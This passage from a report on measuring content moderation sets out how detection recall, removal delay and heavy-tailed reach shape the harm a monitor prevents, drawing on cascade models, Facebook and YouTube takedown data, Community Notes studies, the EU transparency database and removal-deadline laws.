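Raising recall by ten percentage points, to 70%, turns a cascade that grows into one that dies out. Raising it further, to 90%, cuts the average cascade to one-seventh the size. A test set that counts each item once does not measure these effects, because its items do not spread.

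A monitor below the threshold may still prevent a lot of harm. If it caught 60% of posts, cascades would average 32 posts after ten generations, compared with about 89,000 without the monitor, provided the audience were large enough. In a Hawkes process, the number of reactions to each post varies at random around its average, so about 69% of cascades would die out even at an average of 1.2. The other 31% would keep growing and would account for nearly all the harm.

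A monitor prevents less spread the later it acts. If some resharing has already occurred, q is the monitor's recall multiplied by the share of direct reactions still to come. With the timing of the #climatescam kernel, that share is 47% after 10 minutes, so even a monitor that caught every post at that age could not contain a cascade with n above 1.9. After 24 hours, the limit falls to about 1.2.

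The threshold also assumes that n is the same for the first post and all later ones. Eziz (2026), in *Fast Response or Silence*, studied discussions on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, during its first week. In threads with at least one comment, the opening post drew an average of 5.6 direct replies, but each of those replies drew only 0.15, and each reply at the next level drew 0.008. Discussions therefore died out at the second step, although the average for opening posts alone would suggest explosive growth. An evaluator should estimate n separately for original posts and for reactions. On a network like this one, a monitor can prevent nearly all further spread by catching the opening post before anyone replies, but very little by catching the replies.

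### Half-lives and delays to put into the model

Studies that report half-lives differ in what they count. Pfeffer and colleagues repeatedly recorded the views of about 5,000 tweets in January 2023. Sargsyan, Dutta and Pfeffer (2025), in *Half-life of Youtube News Videos*, did the same for 48,406 videos from 75 countries. Both studies measured how long a tweet or video took to reach half of the views it received in its first 24 hours.

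The newest figures for Facebook come from *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation* (2025), in which Edelson, Kovba and colleagues also estimate that removals prevented 24 to 30% of posts' predicted engagement. They followed 2.6 million posts from news and entertainment pages in the summer of 2023 and counted likes, comments and shares (Northeastern University, *Facebook’s content moderation ‘happens too late,’ says new Northeastern research*, 2025). They checked English-language pages only every six hours, so a half-life of a few hours is a rough estimate.

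| Platform | Measure | Time to half | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | Views in the first 24 hours | Median 80 minutes, mean 132 minutes | Pfeffer and colleagues |
| Facebook news and entertainment pages | Total engagement | Median 3 hours | Edelson and colleagues |
| YouTube news videos | Views in the first 24 hours | Median 6 hours, mean about 7 hours | Sargsyan and colleagues |
| Moltbook (AI agents) | First replies to comments that got one | Median 4.55 seconds | Eziz |

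The speed at which content spreads varies more than averages suggest. A tenth of the YouTube videos reached half of their first-day views within 3 hours and another tenth took 10 hours or more, while country averages ranged from 4 to 15 hours. On Moltbook, 88% of replies arrived within 30 seconds, though only about a tenth of comments got any. A monitor that took a minute would have been too late for most of those replies, but a minute would hardly matter on YouTube.

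The Hawkes formula needs the half-life of a post's direct reactions, so none of these half-lives can be used in it directly. View counts include people who saw the post through later reshares, and viewing differs from posting. Using the 80-minute half-life of tweet views instead of the 7.48 minutes for #climatescam would raise the calculated harm reduction at 24 hours from 29% to 50%.

The measured half-life also depends on the observation window. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analyzed eight months of Moltbook and found that a post 10 hours old gets comments at about a tenth of the rate of a post one hour old. Most posts stopped getting comments within hours, but a few drew them for days. Pfeffer and colleagues found a similar decline in tweet views. If reactions follow this pattern exactly from the first minute on, half of the first day's total arrives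 within 38 minutes, but half of the first month's total takes 3.5 hours. *Whose Advantage?* (2022) measures YouTube half-lives in days, using a video's views after 120 days as the total. A half-life measured that way can be much longer than one measured over 24 hours, even if the audience behaves the same.

Typical posts are also a poor guide to the most harmful ones. Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research group, studied Facebook around the 2021 Capitol riot and reported that about 78% of non-viral posts reached 80% of their lifetime engagement within a day, but viral posts took two days. A half-life estimated from ordinary posts would therefore understate how much the late removal of a viral post can still prevent.

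Delays vary as much as half-lives. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) finds that health-related Community Notes on X take a median of 10.4 hours to appear after the misleading post, and the vote on whether they are helpful takes another 7.2 hours. The 7.2 hours cannot include the 88% of notes that never got enough votes for a verdict. An evaluator who reports the delay for completed cases has to count the unfinished ones as misses.

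On Bluesky, software applies most labels for self-harm within seconds, but *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) puts the 95th percentile at several days. When delays vary this much, using their average can misstate the harm reduction. Suppose a monitor removes each post after 10 seconds in 95% of #climatescam cascades and after 10 days in the other 5%. The average delay is 12 hours, for which the Hawkes formula gives a harm reduction of 33%. Calculating harm reduction for each group and then averaging gives 71%. The calculation should therefore use each item's own delay instead of the average.

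## Allowing for the few items that spread widely

Views and reshares are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few items account for much of the total. A post can easily get a hundred times as many views as the average post. The harm a monitor prevents may therefore depend on how it handles a handful of items, and a test set of ordinary size may not include any of them.

### How unevenly content spreads

In *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016) traced about a billion cascades on Twitter from July 2011 to June 2012. Each began when someone posted a link to a news story, video, picture or petition. The average cascade had 1.3 posts. About 1 in 4,000 reached 100 posts, and about 1 in 100,000 reached 1,000.

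Goel and colleagues conclude that an item's popularity depends mostly on its largest single broadcast, in which many people pick it up directly from the same account. They measured the average distance between any two posts in a cascade's tree. If everyone reposts directly from one source, any two reposts are two steps apart, so the average is close to 2. Longer chains raise it. Even for pictures and videos with 10,000 or more reposts, the median was below 3. Petitions spread through longer chains, with a median between 7 and 8, but in all four categories the size of a cascade had little to do with its shape.

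One post from an account with a huge following can matter more than thousands of small reposts, which is one reason to distrust spread models that give everyone a similar number of contacts. When Goel and colleagues simulated equally infectious items on such a network, cascade sizes clustered tightly around the average. Letting infectiousness vary widely produced a heavy tail of cascade sizes, but the large cascades had to grow through long chains, which did not match the Twitter data. A network in which a few accounts had very many contacts fitted the data better, even with equally infectious items, but it did not reproduce the full variety of cascade shapes.

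Cascades of at least 100 posts contain only about 7% of all posts, if the tail of the size distribution keeps the slope it has between 100 and 1,000 posts. Views are probably distributed much less evenly than posts, because a post that ten million people see still counts as one post.

The Twitter data are also old, and recommendation systems now show videos to large audiences even when nobody has reshared them. In *One Platform, Four Languages*, McGrady, Zheng and Zuckerman (2025) drew random samples of public YouTube videos between September 2023 and March 2024.

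| Language | Videos in sample | Median views | Mean views | Views held by top 0.1% | Views held by top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 33,772 | 38 | 7,644 | 54% | 85% |
| Spanish | 10,446 | 39 | 10,883 | 54% | 87% |
| Hindi | 17,142 | 37 | 10,763 | 79% | 94% |
| Russian | 7,031 | 34 | 10,432 | 59% | 86% |

The mean for English videos is about 200 times the median. Heavy tails make these figures uncertain. The top 0.1% of the Hindi sample is only 17 videos, so one or two extremely popular videos could account for much of its higher concentration.

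Zheng, Keeney and colleagues (2026), in *TubeStats and TokStats*, cite a 2025 comparison that found attention significantly more concentrated on X than on YouTube. They also warn that keyword searches return far too many popular videos, so a test set built this way will have the wrong mix of popular and little-viewed items. *Persistent Structural Inequality of Online Interactions Across Platforms* (2026) finds that concentration is stable over time and similar across topics on the same platform. An evaluator with little data on one kind of harm might therefore estimate its concentration from other content on that platform.

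A monitor cannot prevent most harm just by watching a short list, because the top items are a small share of all content but still numerous. YouTube had nearly 15 billion videos in mid-2024, so the top 0.1% would be about 15 million. On Facebook, the 20 most viewed web domains together had only about 0.3% of Feed views in the last quarter of 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

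### How many views removed videos had

Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement* groups removed videos by how many views they had before removal. The figures below cover 9,456,987 videos removed between October and December 2024. Kashmir Reader's *India leads global list of YouTube takedowns* (2025) identifies the quarter. The last two columns are calculated from the limits of each view range.

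| Views before removal | Share of removed videos | Fewest possible views, in millions | Most possible views, in millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.88% | 0 | 0 |
| 1–10 | 25.33% | 2.4 | 24 |
| 11–100 | 9.47% | 10 | 90 |
| 101–1,000 | 6.47% | 62 | 612 |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2.58% | 244 | 2,440 |
| Over 10,000 | 1.27% | 1,201 | No limit |

YouTube removed 80% of these videos at ten views or fewer. That 80% received at most 1.6% of the total views, calculated by assigning 10 views to each video in the 1–10 range and the minimum for its range to each more popular video. The top 1.27% received at least 27%, calculated by assigning 10,001 views to each of those videos and the maximum for its range to every other video. Google's figures for the previous quarter give similar limits, 1.5% and 30%.

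All of these views happened before removal, so they measure exposure that YouTube failed to prevent. The exposure it did prevent is much harder to estimate. If the 5.2 million videos removed at zero views would each have had 38 views, the median for English-language videos, removing them prevented about 200 million views. If they would have averaged 7,644 views, the mean for English-language videos, removing them prevented about 40 billion. The mean is the right average for estimating a total, but it depends on a few hits, and videos that break the rules may be less popular than others.

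The table also omits violating videos that YouTube never found and 54 million videos that YouTube removed by terminating their channels. Constantin (2026) reports in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* that YouTube terminated 16 channels with 4.7 billion views, about three times the minimum combined views of all the videos in the table. Google's *Transparency Center* lists more than 20.7 million removed videos for the second half of 2025 but does not break them down by views.

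TikTok's headline figures are also percentages of videos. According to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), TikTok removed about 188.3 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, 99.5% of them before any user reported them and 92.7% within 24 hours. The other 7.3%, almost 14 million videos, took longer to remove. If views of the removed videos were as concentrated as views on YouTube, these late removals could account for most of the exposure.

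### Sampling error

Suppose that 1 harmful item in 1,000 spreads widely and that these items cause most of the harm. A test set of 500 randomly chosen harmful items has a 61% chance (0.999^500) of containing none of them, and an evaluator using such a set might calculate a misleadingly narrow margin of error. A test set needs about 3,000 harmful items to have a 95% chance of including at least one that spreads widely. If only 1 item in 1,000 is harmful, finding 3,000 harmful items by random sampling means labeling about three million items.

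Even when the data include the large items, chance has a big effect on harm-weighted recall. In the earlier example, 990 harmful items on a platform would get 100 views each and 10 would get 100,000 each. If a monitor has an independent 80% chance of catching each item, recall and harm-weighted recall both average 80%, but the standard deviation is 1.3 percentage points for recall and 11.5 points for harm-weighted recall.

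The monitor has an 11% chance of catching all ten large items, which gives a harm-weighted recall of about 98%. It has a 12% chance of catching six or fewer, which gives about 62% or less. Harm-weighted recall may therefore differ by more than 30 points between a good quarter and a bad one, even if the monitor hasn't changed.

If the chance of catching each item is r and there are N items, the standard deviations are:

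Recall: √(r(1 − r) / N)

Harm-weighted recall: √(r(1 − r) / M), where M = (ΣH)² / ΣH²

M is the effective sample size, the number of equally harmful items that would give the same uncertainty. Here it is 12, although there are 1,000 items. Adding more items that cause little harm would barely change it. Pooling four similar quarters would raise it to 48 and halve the standard deviation, if the monitor stayed the same.

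### Taleb's argument about binary scores

Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, argues more generally that binary forecasts, which are either right or wrong, differ from most real payoffs, which vary in size. Taleb's example is a trader who expects the market to rise but bets on a fall. The bet makes sense if a fall is unlikely but would be very large. Someone who counted only how often the bet paid off would think the trader incompetent.

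The average of right-or-wrong scores approaches a bell curve with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the chance of being right and n is the number of forecasts. This is the formula for recall given above, and it holds whatever the distribution of the underlying quantity. A running total of payoffs, however, has the same kind of tail as that quantity. If the tail is heavy, it takes far more data to tell good performance from luck.

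Taleb also calculates how much is lost by recording only whether a case exceeds a threshold, and not its size. In a Pareto distribution, a common model of heavy tails, the chance of exceeding a large value x is proportional to x^−α, and cases above a threshold average α/(α − 1) times the threshold. For α = 1.16, which corresponds to the rule that 20% of people own 80% of the land, they average more than seven times the threshold. For a bell curve, the ratio of this average to the threshold approaches 1 as the threshold rises.

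If views in YouTube's top range, above 10,000, followed a Pareto distribution with α = 1.16, the videos in that range would have averaged 72,500 views before removal. Their share of the views would then be at least 73%, compared with the minimum of 27% calculated from the limits alone.

Taleb says that a good binary record can sometimes indicate bad real performance. This would be true of a monitor that reached high recall by catching small items and missing large ones, but a monitor need not behave this way. If it has the same chance of catching every item, this quarter's recall predicts next quarter's harm-weighted recall better than this quarter's harm-weighted recall does, because recall is less noisy. A drop in the catch rate from 80% to 76% would lower recall by about three standard deviations, but would be undetectable in harm-weighted recall.

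The argument is also weaker where harm grows little with spread. Taleb accepts binary scores for binary outcomes, and the harm from dangerous instructions on a specialist forum is nearly binary. The argument does not apply to private chatbot replies of similar severity. Taleb treats quantities with a very high upper limit as unlimited in practice, which seems reasonable for public platforms with billions of users, even though that number is finite.

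### Why detection and spread may be related

With heavy tails, even a weak correlation between catching an item and the harm it would do opens a large gap between recall and harm-weighted recall:

Harm-weighted recall − recall = correlation × √(r(1 − r)) × (standard deviation of H / mean of H)

In the 1,000-item example, the standard deviation of harm is nine times the mean. A monitor that catches 796 small items and 4 large ones has 80% recall but 44% harm-weighted recall. This gap comes from a correlation of −0.1 between an item's harm and whether the monitor catches it, which a researcher might well dismiss as negligible.

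User reports raise the correlation because a post with more viewers has more people who might report it. Suppose 1 viewer in 10,000 reports a harmful post, and the platform removes it at the first report. An item that would get 100 views has a 1% chance of being reported, while one that would get 100,000 is almost certain to be. In the same population, reports alone would give a recall of 2% and a harm-weighted recall of 91%.

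Reports also take time to arrive. The first report would come after 10,000 views on average, so a platform that acted on it immediately would prevent about 82% of total views. If the platform waited for five reports, it would prevent only about 46%. A delay between report and removal would lower both figures.

Measures of how much a platform finds by itself can therefore understate what users contribute. Automated systems were the first to flag 96.5% of the videos in Google's table, and users were the first to flag 266,797 videos, or 2.8%. About 120,000 of the removed videos had more than 10,000 views, so users could have been the first to flag all of these, although the figures don't show that they were.

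Novelty can lower the correlation. Classifiers learn from past violations, so they are good at finding similar material but may miss a new hoax, a new slang term or footage of a very recent event. If people are also more likely to share new material, the monitor will tend to miss the items that spread furthest. People who want a large audience also have a reason to learn what classifiers catch and avoid it. The vaccine-skeptical links on Facebook followed a similar pattern, since the ones fact-checkers had flagged received only 0.3% of the views.

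Both effects can occur on one platform, since classifiers may miss a new hoax at first and users may report it once it is popular. Overall harm-weighted recall could then look good even though the classifiers are weakest on the items that matter most. An evaluator can separate the two effects by calculating recall for each detection method and each range of expected views. The ranges should use the views an item would have had without the monitor, because an item removed early gets few views even if it would have spread widely.

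### Choosing what to review first

Human reviewers can check only some of the posts that software or users flag. To prevent the most harm, they should start with the posts where a review has the highest expected value:

Expected harm prevented = probability of violation × severity × predicted further views

This formula assumes that harm grows with views, that reviewers judge correctly and that every review takes the same time. If some reviews take longer, the platform can divide by review time. The formula doesn't use past views directly, since removing a post that has stopped spreading prevents almost no harm. Meta's integrity value follows similar logic.

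The table applies the formula to three invented posts.

| Post | Probability of violation | Severity weight | Predicted further views | Expected harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spam | 95% | 1 | 200 | 190 |
| Possible hoax | 30% | 1 | 20,000 | 6,000 |
| Possible violent threat | 60% | 50 | 500 | 15,000 |

With time for two reviews, a team that ranks items only by their probability of being violations checks the spam and the threat. On average, it finds 1.55 violations and prevents 15,190 units of harm. A team that ranks items by expected harm checks the threat and the hoax, and on average finds 0.9 violations but prevents 21,000 units. A manager who judged the teams by how many reviews led to a removal would prefer the first team.

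Predicting spread is difficult before a post has started to spread. In the data of Goel and colleagues, about 1 in 100,000 new cascades reached 1,000 posts, compared with about 1 in 25 of those that had already reached 100. Early size is therefore very informative, but most cascades that reach 100 posts still do not reach 1,000.

A platform can still do well with a simple rule, such as reviewing every cascade when it reaches 100 posts. It would have to check only 1 in 4,000 cascades. If it acted at once, it could prevent 90% of the posts in a cascade that would otherwise reach 1,000. The rule would not prevent harm from smaller cascades, and it would be too late for a single post already seen by an account's millions of followers.

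Information about who posted an item can help predict its reach before it has spread at all. If popularity depends on large broadcasts, the follower counts of the accounts that share an item should be a useful predictor. Guinaudeau (2025) found that attention was extremely concentrated on a small group of producers in random samples of US TikTok videos, which suggests that an uploader's past audience is informative too. But a new account can have a hit, and people who expect a platform to remove their accounts often start new ones.

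*Short-video Propagation Influence Rating* (2025) introduces a dataset of 117,720 short videos and a model that predicts each video's eventual level of influence rather than an exact number. According to the paper, a few topics account for most of the popularity, and such long tails make spread harder to analyze.

Rough categories of predicted popularity may be enough for ordering a review queue when a few videos get most of the views. Suppose views of flagged videos would be as concentrated as those on English-language YouTube, where the top 1% of videos get 85% of views. If a forecast places all of the top 1% of flagged videos in the first tenth of the queue, reviewers who finish only that tenth will have checked the videos with at least 85% of the eventual views. The sooner they review those videos, the more of those views they can prevent.

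The forecast should estimate average further views, not the typical outcome. Suppose one post has a median forecast of 3,000 views, and another has a median of 1,000 but a much wider range of likely outcomes. If the natural logarithm of views follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 for the first post and 2 for the second, the averages are about 3,400 and 7,400. If the posts are equally severe and equally likely to be violations, reviewers should check the second one first, even though it will probably get fewer views.

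## What takedown-timing studies have measured

Spread models predict what a removal should prevent. Several research teams have instead studied posts that actually disappeared from a platform and estimated how much more attention each would have received had it stayed up.

### Predicting what a removed post would have gained

Deleted posts also disappear from the tools that platforms offer researchers, so somebody has to be recording posts before they are removed. Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation*, had such a record by luck. An earlier project had checked the Facebook pages of 2,551 US news publishers and influencers every day, including the weeks around the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. From about 2 million posts, they estimated prevented engagement as follows:

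1. Record the engagement of each post until the last day it was visible.
2. For posts from the same page that stayed up, average the engagement gained at each age.
3. Add up the average engagement that comes after the age at which the removed post was last seen. This sum is the prevented engagement.
4. Divide it by the post's predicted total, which is the engagement it had already gained plus the prevented engagement.

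If a post had 300 engagements when it disappeared, and comparable posts gain another 100 after that age, the removal prevented 100 of an expected 400 engagements, or 25%.

Goldstein and colleagues treated posts with at least 14,600 engagements separately because viral posts gain engagement over a longer period. For pages with few viral posts, they used an average over viral posts from all pages.

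The method was tested on 10,000 posts that had stayed up, by treating each as if it had disappeared at a typical age for a removal. The predicted total engagement was within 3.2% of the true total for ordinary posts and 4.5% for viral ones. The error is larger as a share of prevented engagement, because most of each total was engagement the post already had, and all of the error falls on the rest. If the prevented part is about a fifth of the total, an error of 3.2% of the total is about 15% of the prevented engagement.

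The test also seems to have sorted posts by their final popularity. It included 71 viral posts, or 0.71%, which matches the share of all posts that eventually went viral. But nobody knows how popular a removed post would have become. If a post is removed at 5,000 engagements on its way to 100,000, the method treats it as ordinary and estimates that the removal prevented only the small amount of engagement an ordinary post would still have gained. Viral posts accounted for 45% of all engagement in the three weeks before the riot, so the method could substantially understate how much engagement early removals prevent.

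A test on surviving posts also cannot show whether removed posts would have behaved like them.

### What removals on Facebook prevented

Between December 14 and January 3, the baseline period, 3,843 posts disappeared. Half of them were last seen within 21 hours of publication. Goldstein and colleagues estimate that the removals prevented 21.2% of the posts' predicted engagement.

Only 61 of these posts were viral, but they had 44.8% of the engagement. They also stayed up slightly longer, with a median of 24 hours. In the hour before the median removal time, a viral post gained 1,583 engagements on average and an ordinary post gained 7.5. At those rates, removing the 61 viral posts an hour sooner would have prevented about 97,000 engagements, compared with about 28,000 for all 3,782 ordinary posts.

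Edelson and colleagues estimated 24 to 30% for 2.6 million posts from 2023, using a machine-learning model to predict each post's future engagement. The posts came from 17,504 pages in English, Ukrainian and Russian. Between 0.2% and 0.7% of posts disappeared, depending on the language, and Edelson told Northeastern University that most of them were "a variety of spam." The two studies found similar results for very different posts, but several researchers worked on both, so this is not an independent replication.

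Both figures correspond to the second factor in the formula for the harm-prevented share, the average remaining share of the items the monitor caught, with engagement used as a proxy for harm. They are not the share of all harm that Facebook prevented. If the removed posts accounted for half of the harm from all harmful posts that got online, a remaining share of 21.2% would mean that removals prevented 10.6% of that harm. However, the studies don't include anything Facebook blocked before publication. Goldstein and colleagues cite Facebook's claim that it removes up to 90% of violations before anyone is likely to have seen them.

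Facebook's response to the riot shows why the choice of denominator matters. On January 11, the company announced it would remove posts containing "Stop the Steal," the slogan of people who claimed the presidential election had been stolen. Over the next four days, 575 posts a day disappeared, many of them old, compared with 183 a day in the baseline period. The first row of the table is calculated from the other two.

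| Posts removed January 12–15 | Number | Engagement before removal | Share of engagement prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last seen within 30 hours of publication | 1,225 | 0.76 million | About 42% |
| Last seen later | 1,075 | 2.50 million | 0.6% |
| All | 2,300 | 3.26 million | 14.9% |

The late removals prevented almost no engagement but made up nearly half of the removed posts, so a count of removed posts would overstate their effect. The fall in the overall share of engagement prevented, from 21.2% to 14.9%, is also misleading, because removals prevented about 142,000 engagements a day in this period, three times as many as in the baseline period. The share fell because the posts removed late added 2.5 million engagements to the denominator.

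A platform judged by this share could improve its score by leaving old harmful posts online. To avoid rewarding that, an evaluator should divide by the harm from all harmful posts, including those the platform never removed. This requires an estimate of what the platform missed, which neither Facebook study includes.

### What outside observers cannot see

Both studies count engagement because they had no data on views, so their figures leave out people who read a post and scroll on. On X, about 41% of views but only 25% of reposts were still to come when a Community Note appeared. If Facebook is similar, its removals prevented a larger share of views than of engagement.

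Outside observers also cannot see who removed a post or why. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children told Goldstein and colleagues that it deletes its own posts about missing children when the children are found. The data included 185 such posts, with 344,000 engagements, about 3% of the engagement on all removed posts. The method would count the engagement lost to these deletions as a success of moderation.

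The pattern of removal times changed sharply at 30 hours on many unrelated pages, so Goldstein and colleagues think Facebook removed most of the other posts. The shared timing is a good reason to suspect a common process, but it doesn't show that the posts were harmful.

Checking once a day causes both overestimates and underestimates of the engagement that removals prevent. A post may have stayed up for almost 24 hours after the last check that found it, gaining engagement that the method counts as prevented. The data may also miss posts that Facebook removed within hours, and those early removals prevent the most engagement.

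Finally, the method assumes that people who would have engaged with a removed post do not engage with a similar one instead. But *Facebook's Architecture Undermines Vaccine Misinformation Removal Efforts* (2022) found that engagement with anti-vaccine pages returned to its earlier trend after removals.

### Corrections that arrive at different speeds

Community Notes on X offer a better comparison group, since many posts have a proposed note that never appears. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter and colleagues followed 40,078 posts with proposed notes, 6,757 of which had a note appear. For each of these, they built a synthetic control, a weighted average of posts without a note. They chose the weights so that the average closely matched the post's views, replies, likes and reposts before the note appeared. The estimated effect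 of the note is the difference between the post and its synthetic control afterwards.

This solves a problem with the Facebook method, which predicts the same further engagement for two ordinary posts from one page if they disappear at the same age, even if one is far more popular. As a check, Slaughter and colleagues treated each note as if it had appeared an hour earlier. They found no effect in that hour, as expected if the comparison is sound.

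As with reposts, the effect on likes and replies is much smaller over a post's whole life than after the note appears (13.3% versus 44.1% for likes, and 6.9% versus 21.9% for replies).

The table splits the posts into four equal groups by how quickly they received a note. The share of reposts still to come when the note appeared is again the reduction in all reposts divided by the reduction in reposts after the note.

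| Note appeared after | Cut in later reposts | Cut in all reposts | Reposts prevented per post | Reposts still to come (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% | 673 | 50% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% | 285 | 28% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% | 95 | 11% |
| Over 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% | 2 | About 2% |

The fastest quarter of notes accounted for 64% of the prevented reposts. The last column also shows the most that removing the post at the same moment could have prevented, since removal stops all further reposts. On these posts, removal in the second half of the first day would have prevented about 28% of reposts, close to the estimates for Facebook.

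The groups may differ in more than speed, for example if people write notes sooner for posts that are spreading fast. In the slowest group, views after the note were 13.6% higher than in the synthetic control, and Slaughter and colleagues suggest that a late note may draw attention to a stale post. They could not estimate how many misleading posts never receive a note, so these figures, like those for Facebook, don't measure recall.

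### How long illegal posts stay up in the EU

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to submit a record of each moderation decision, called a statement of reasons, to a public database. Each record includes the dates of the post and the decision. Truong and colleagues used these dates to calculate how long illegal posts had stayed up on five platforms in 2024. They kept only the records in which the platform had explicitly classified the content as illegal, about 513,000.

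They then fitted an exponential curve to each platform's delays. On this curve, the chance that a post is still up after time t is e^(−t/τ), where τ is the average delay. Half of the posts are gone after 0.69τ, which is the value in the last column.

| Platform | Records | Average delay | Half of posts removed within |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 90,409 | 6 days | 4 days |
| Facebook | 8,613 | 31 days | 21 days |
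| Instagram | 3,005 | 87 days | 60 days |
| Snapchat | 2,142 | 136 days | 94 days |
| YouTube | 408,400 | 286 days | 198 days |

In one simulation, removing illegal content almost eliminated its spread when the average delay was under nine hours, and had little effect when it exceeded 46 days. By that standard, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube removed content too late to reduce its spread much.

Delays varied widely between kinds of content, which the averages don't show. On YouTube, the fitted delay ranged from 12 days for one type of illegal content to 2,362 days for another. On TikTok, the range was 1 to 54 days.

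The database has serious faults, some of which directly affect these figures. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, analyzed all 353 million records that eight social networks submitted in the database's first 100 days. Almost every platform cited its own rules, not the law, in over 99% of its records. Truong and colleagues therefore worked with a small part of the data that may be unusual. TikTok reported acting on the day of posting in 89% of all its decisions from those 100 days, and Instagram reported acting within a week in 82%. The table therefore doesn't show that a typical removal on Instagram takes months.

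Unlike the other platforms, X classified everything it acted on as illegal. It reported that it made every decision on the day the content was posted and that 99.8% of the content was synthetic media, such as AI-generated images. Trujillo and colleagues found more inconsistencies in X's data than in any other platform's, and Truong and colleagues left X out of their study.

Data-entry errors can badly distort an average. Truong and colleagues discarded 2,949 TikTok records that gave the date of the post as January 1, 2000, before TikTok existed. Keeping them would have raised TikTok's simple average delay by about 280 days.

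The database also leaves out illegal posts that a platform never removed, so the true average time online is longer than the records suggest. Researchers cannot link a record to its post to find out how many people saw it. The database's legal purposes include helping to monitor the spread of illegal content, but Groesch, Birrer and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Big data, small answers* that it falls short of its objectives.

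Many of these problems remain. In their 2026 study of the second half of 2025, Trujillo and colleagues found 36 days on which TikTok submitted nothing. The median time between a decision and its appearance in the database was 17.6 days for TikTok and 30.9 days for X. Because this delay is in reporting rather than removal, an evaluator who mistakenly used the submission date would add weeks to the estimated time online. An evaluator who downloaded the data too soon would miss many recent decisions.

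### Why the estimates for one day differ

The simulation gives a reduction of about 60% for removal after about a day, while the data from Facebook and X suggest 20 to 30%. Part of the gap arises because the simulated delay is an average, and early removals add more to the reduction than late ones take away.

Figures from the 2023 Facebook study give a rough estimate of how much random delays matter. Half of a typical post's engagement came within 3 hours and, according to Northeastern University, 83.5% came within 48 hours. A power-law curve through these two points puts 22% of engagement after the first 24 hours, between the Hawkes model's estimates of 13% and 29% for its two hashtags. A platform that removed every post at exactly 24 hours would prevent that 22%. If the delays instead followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 24 hours, it would prevent about 31%. Random delays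 therefore explain only about a quarter of the difference between 22% and 60%.

More of it probably comes from the simulated feeds. In each step of the simulation, users post or reshare at rates that Truong and colleagues took from average daily activity on Twitter, so one step represents about a day. With an average delay of one day, an illegal post has a 63% chance of removal at each step, which is suspiciously close to the 60% reduction. With an average delay of nine hours, the chance is 93%. On a real platform, a post can reach most of its audience within a few hours, but a simulation with daily steps cannot represent that. Its results for delays of less than a day are probably much too optimistic.

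The simulation's 60% is a reduction in reach, the number of people who see any illegal content, whereas the Facebook studies measure engagement with individual posts. Someone who sees one illegal post instead of five still counts toward reach, although their exposure has fallen by 80%. The simulation also eventually removes every illegal post, deleting it from all feeds at once, including reshares.

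The measurements from Facebook and X are the better guide to what removing a post at a given age prevents, although they cover news publishers and misleading posts rather than illegal content. The simulation is more useful for comparing average delays long enough that its daily time steps don't matter.

### Deadlines that start at notice

Lawmakers have tried to speed up removals by setting deadlines. Germany's Network Enforcement Act combined its 24-hour limit with one of seven days for content that was less obviously illegal, and Austria passed a similar law. The Digital Services Act replaced these limits with looser duties, such as handling notices in "a timely manner." Other laws do set a number of hours:

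- The EU's regulation on terrorist content gives a platform one hour from the time it receives a removal order.
- The US Take It Down Act gives it 48 hours from a valid request by, or on behalf of, a person shown in an intimate image published without consent.
- India's rules, as amended in February 2026, give it three hours from a court order or government notice.

The UK's Online Safety Act, as passed in 2023, requires services to remove illegal content swiftly once they become aware of it, but sets no general limit in hours.

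Under all of these laws, the time limit starts when somebody notifies the platform of the content or the platform otherwise learns of it. None of them limits how long a post can circulate before that. The next table uses the curve from the previous section to show how much engagement is still to come when the platform acts.

| Notice arrives | Removal 1 hour after notice | Removal 24 hours after notice | Removal 48 hours after notice |
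|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour after posting | 57% | 22% | 16% |
| 24 hours after posting | 22% | 17% | 14% |

Shortening the deadline from 48 hours to one hour raises the prevented share from 16% to 57% if the notice arrives quickly, but only from 14% to 22% if the notice takes a day.

Compliance figures also exclude the time before notice. Truong and colleagues point out that the median times in platforms' transparency reports run from notice to action. A platform that removed every post one hour after notice would report a median of one hour, even if each notice came a week after publication. An evaluator needs the time from publication to removal, and preferably also the time from publication to notice, to tell slow detection from slow review.

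The main objection to short deadlines is that they lead platforms to remove lawful content. Checking a report takes time, and if a platform can be fined for missing the deadline but not for removing a lawful post, it has a reason to remove anything doubtful. France's Avia law would have required platforms to remove obviously illegal content within 24 hours of a report. The Constitutional Council struck down this requirement in June 2020 because it threatened freedom of expression. The Council objected that platforms would have had to judge legality very quickly, without a court and at the risk of heavy fines.

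Truong and colleagues cite a report by the Future of Free Speech project, which collected comments on Facebook and YouTube in Germany, France and Sweden over two weeks in 2023. Of the comments that later disappeared, between 87.5% and 99.7% were legal, depending on the country and platform. These figures do not show how many lawful comments disappeared because of a legal deadline, since commenters or page owners may have deleted some of them, and platforms may remove legal comments that break their own rules.

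Whether a short deadline is worth the loss of lawful posts depends partly on how soon notices arrive. Suppose users report 1,000 equally popular posts, 300 of them illegal. A platform can remove all of them an hour after notice without review, or it can take 24 hours and remove only the illegal ones. If notices arrive an hour after posting, skipping the review removes 700 lawful posts and prevents as much additional engagement as about 105 illegal posts would receive over their lifetimes. If notices arrive a day after posting, skipping the review still removes 700 lawful posts, but the additional engagement it prevents falls to the lifetime total of about 15 illegal posts.

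## Auditing what got through by sampling views

Takedown studies start from removed posts, so they leave out harmful posts that stayed online. A platform can fill this gap by randomly sampling views, including views of content nobody has flagged, and checking what people saw. Meta calls the share of views that went to violating content "prevalence", and YouTube calls it the "violative view rate".

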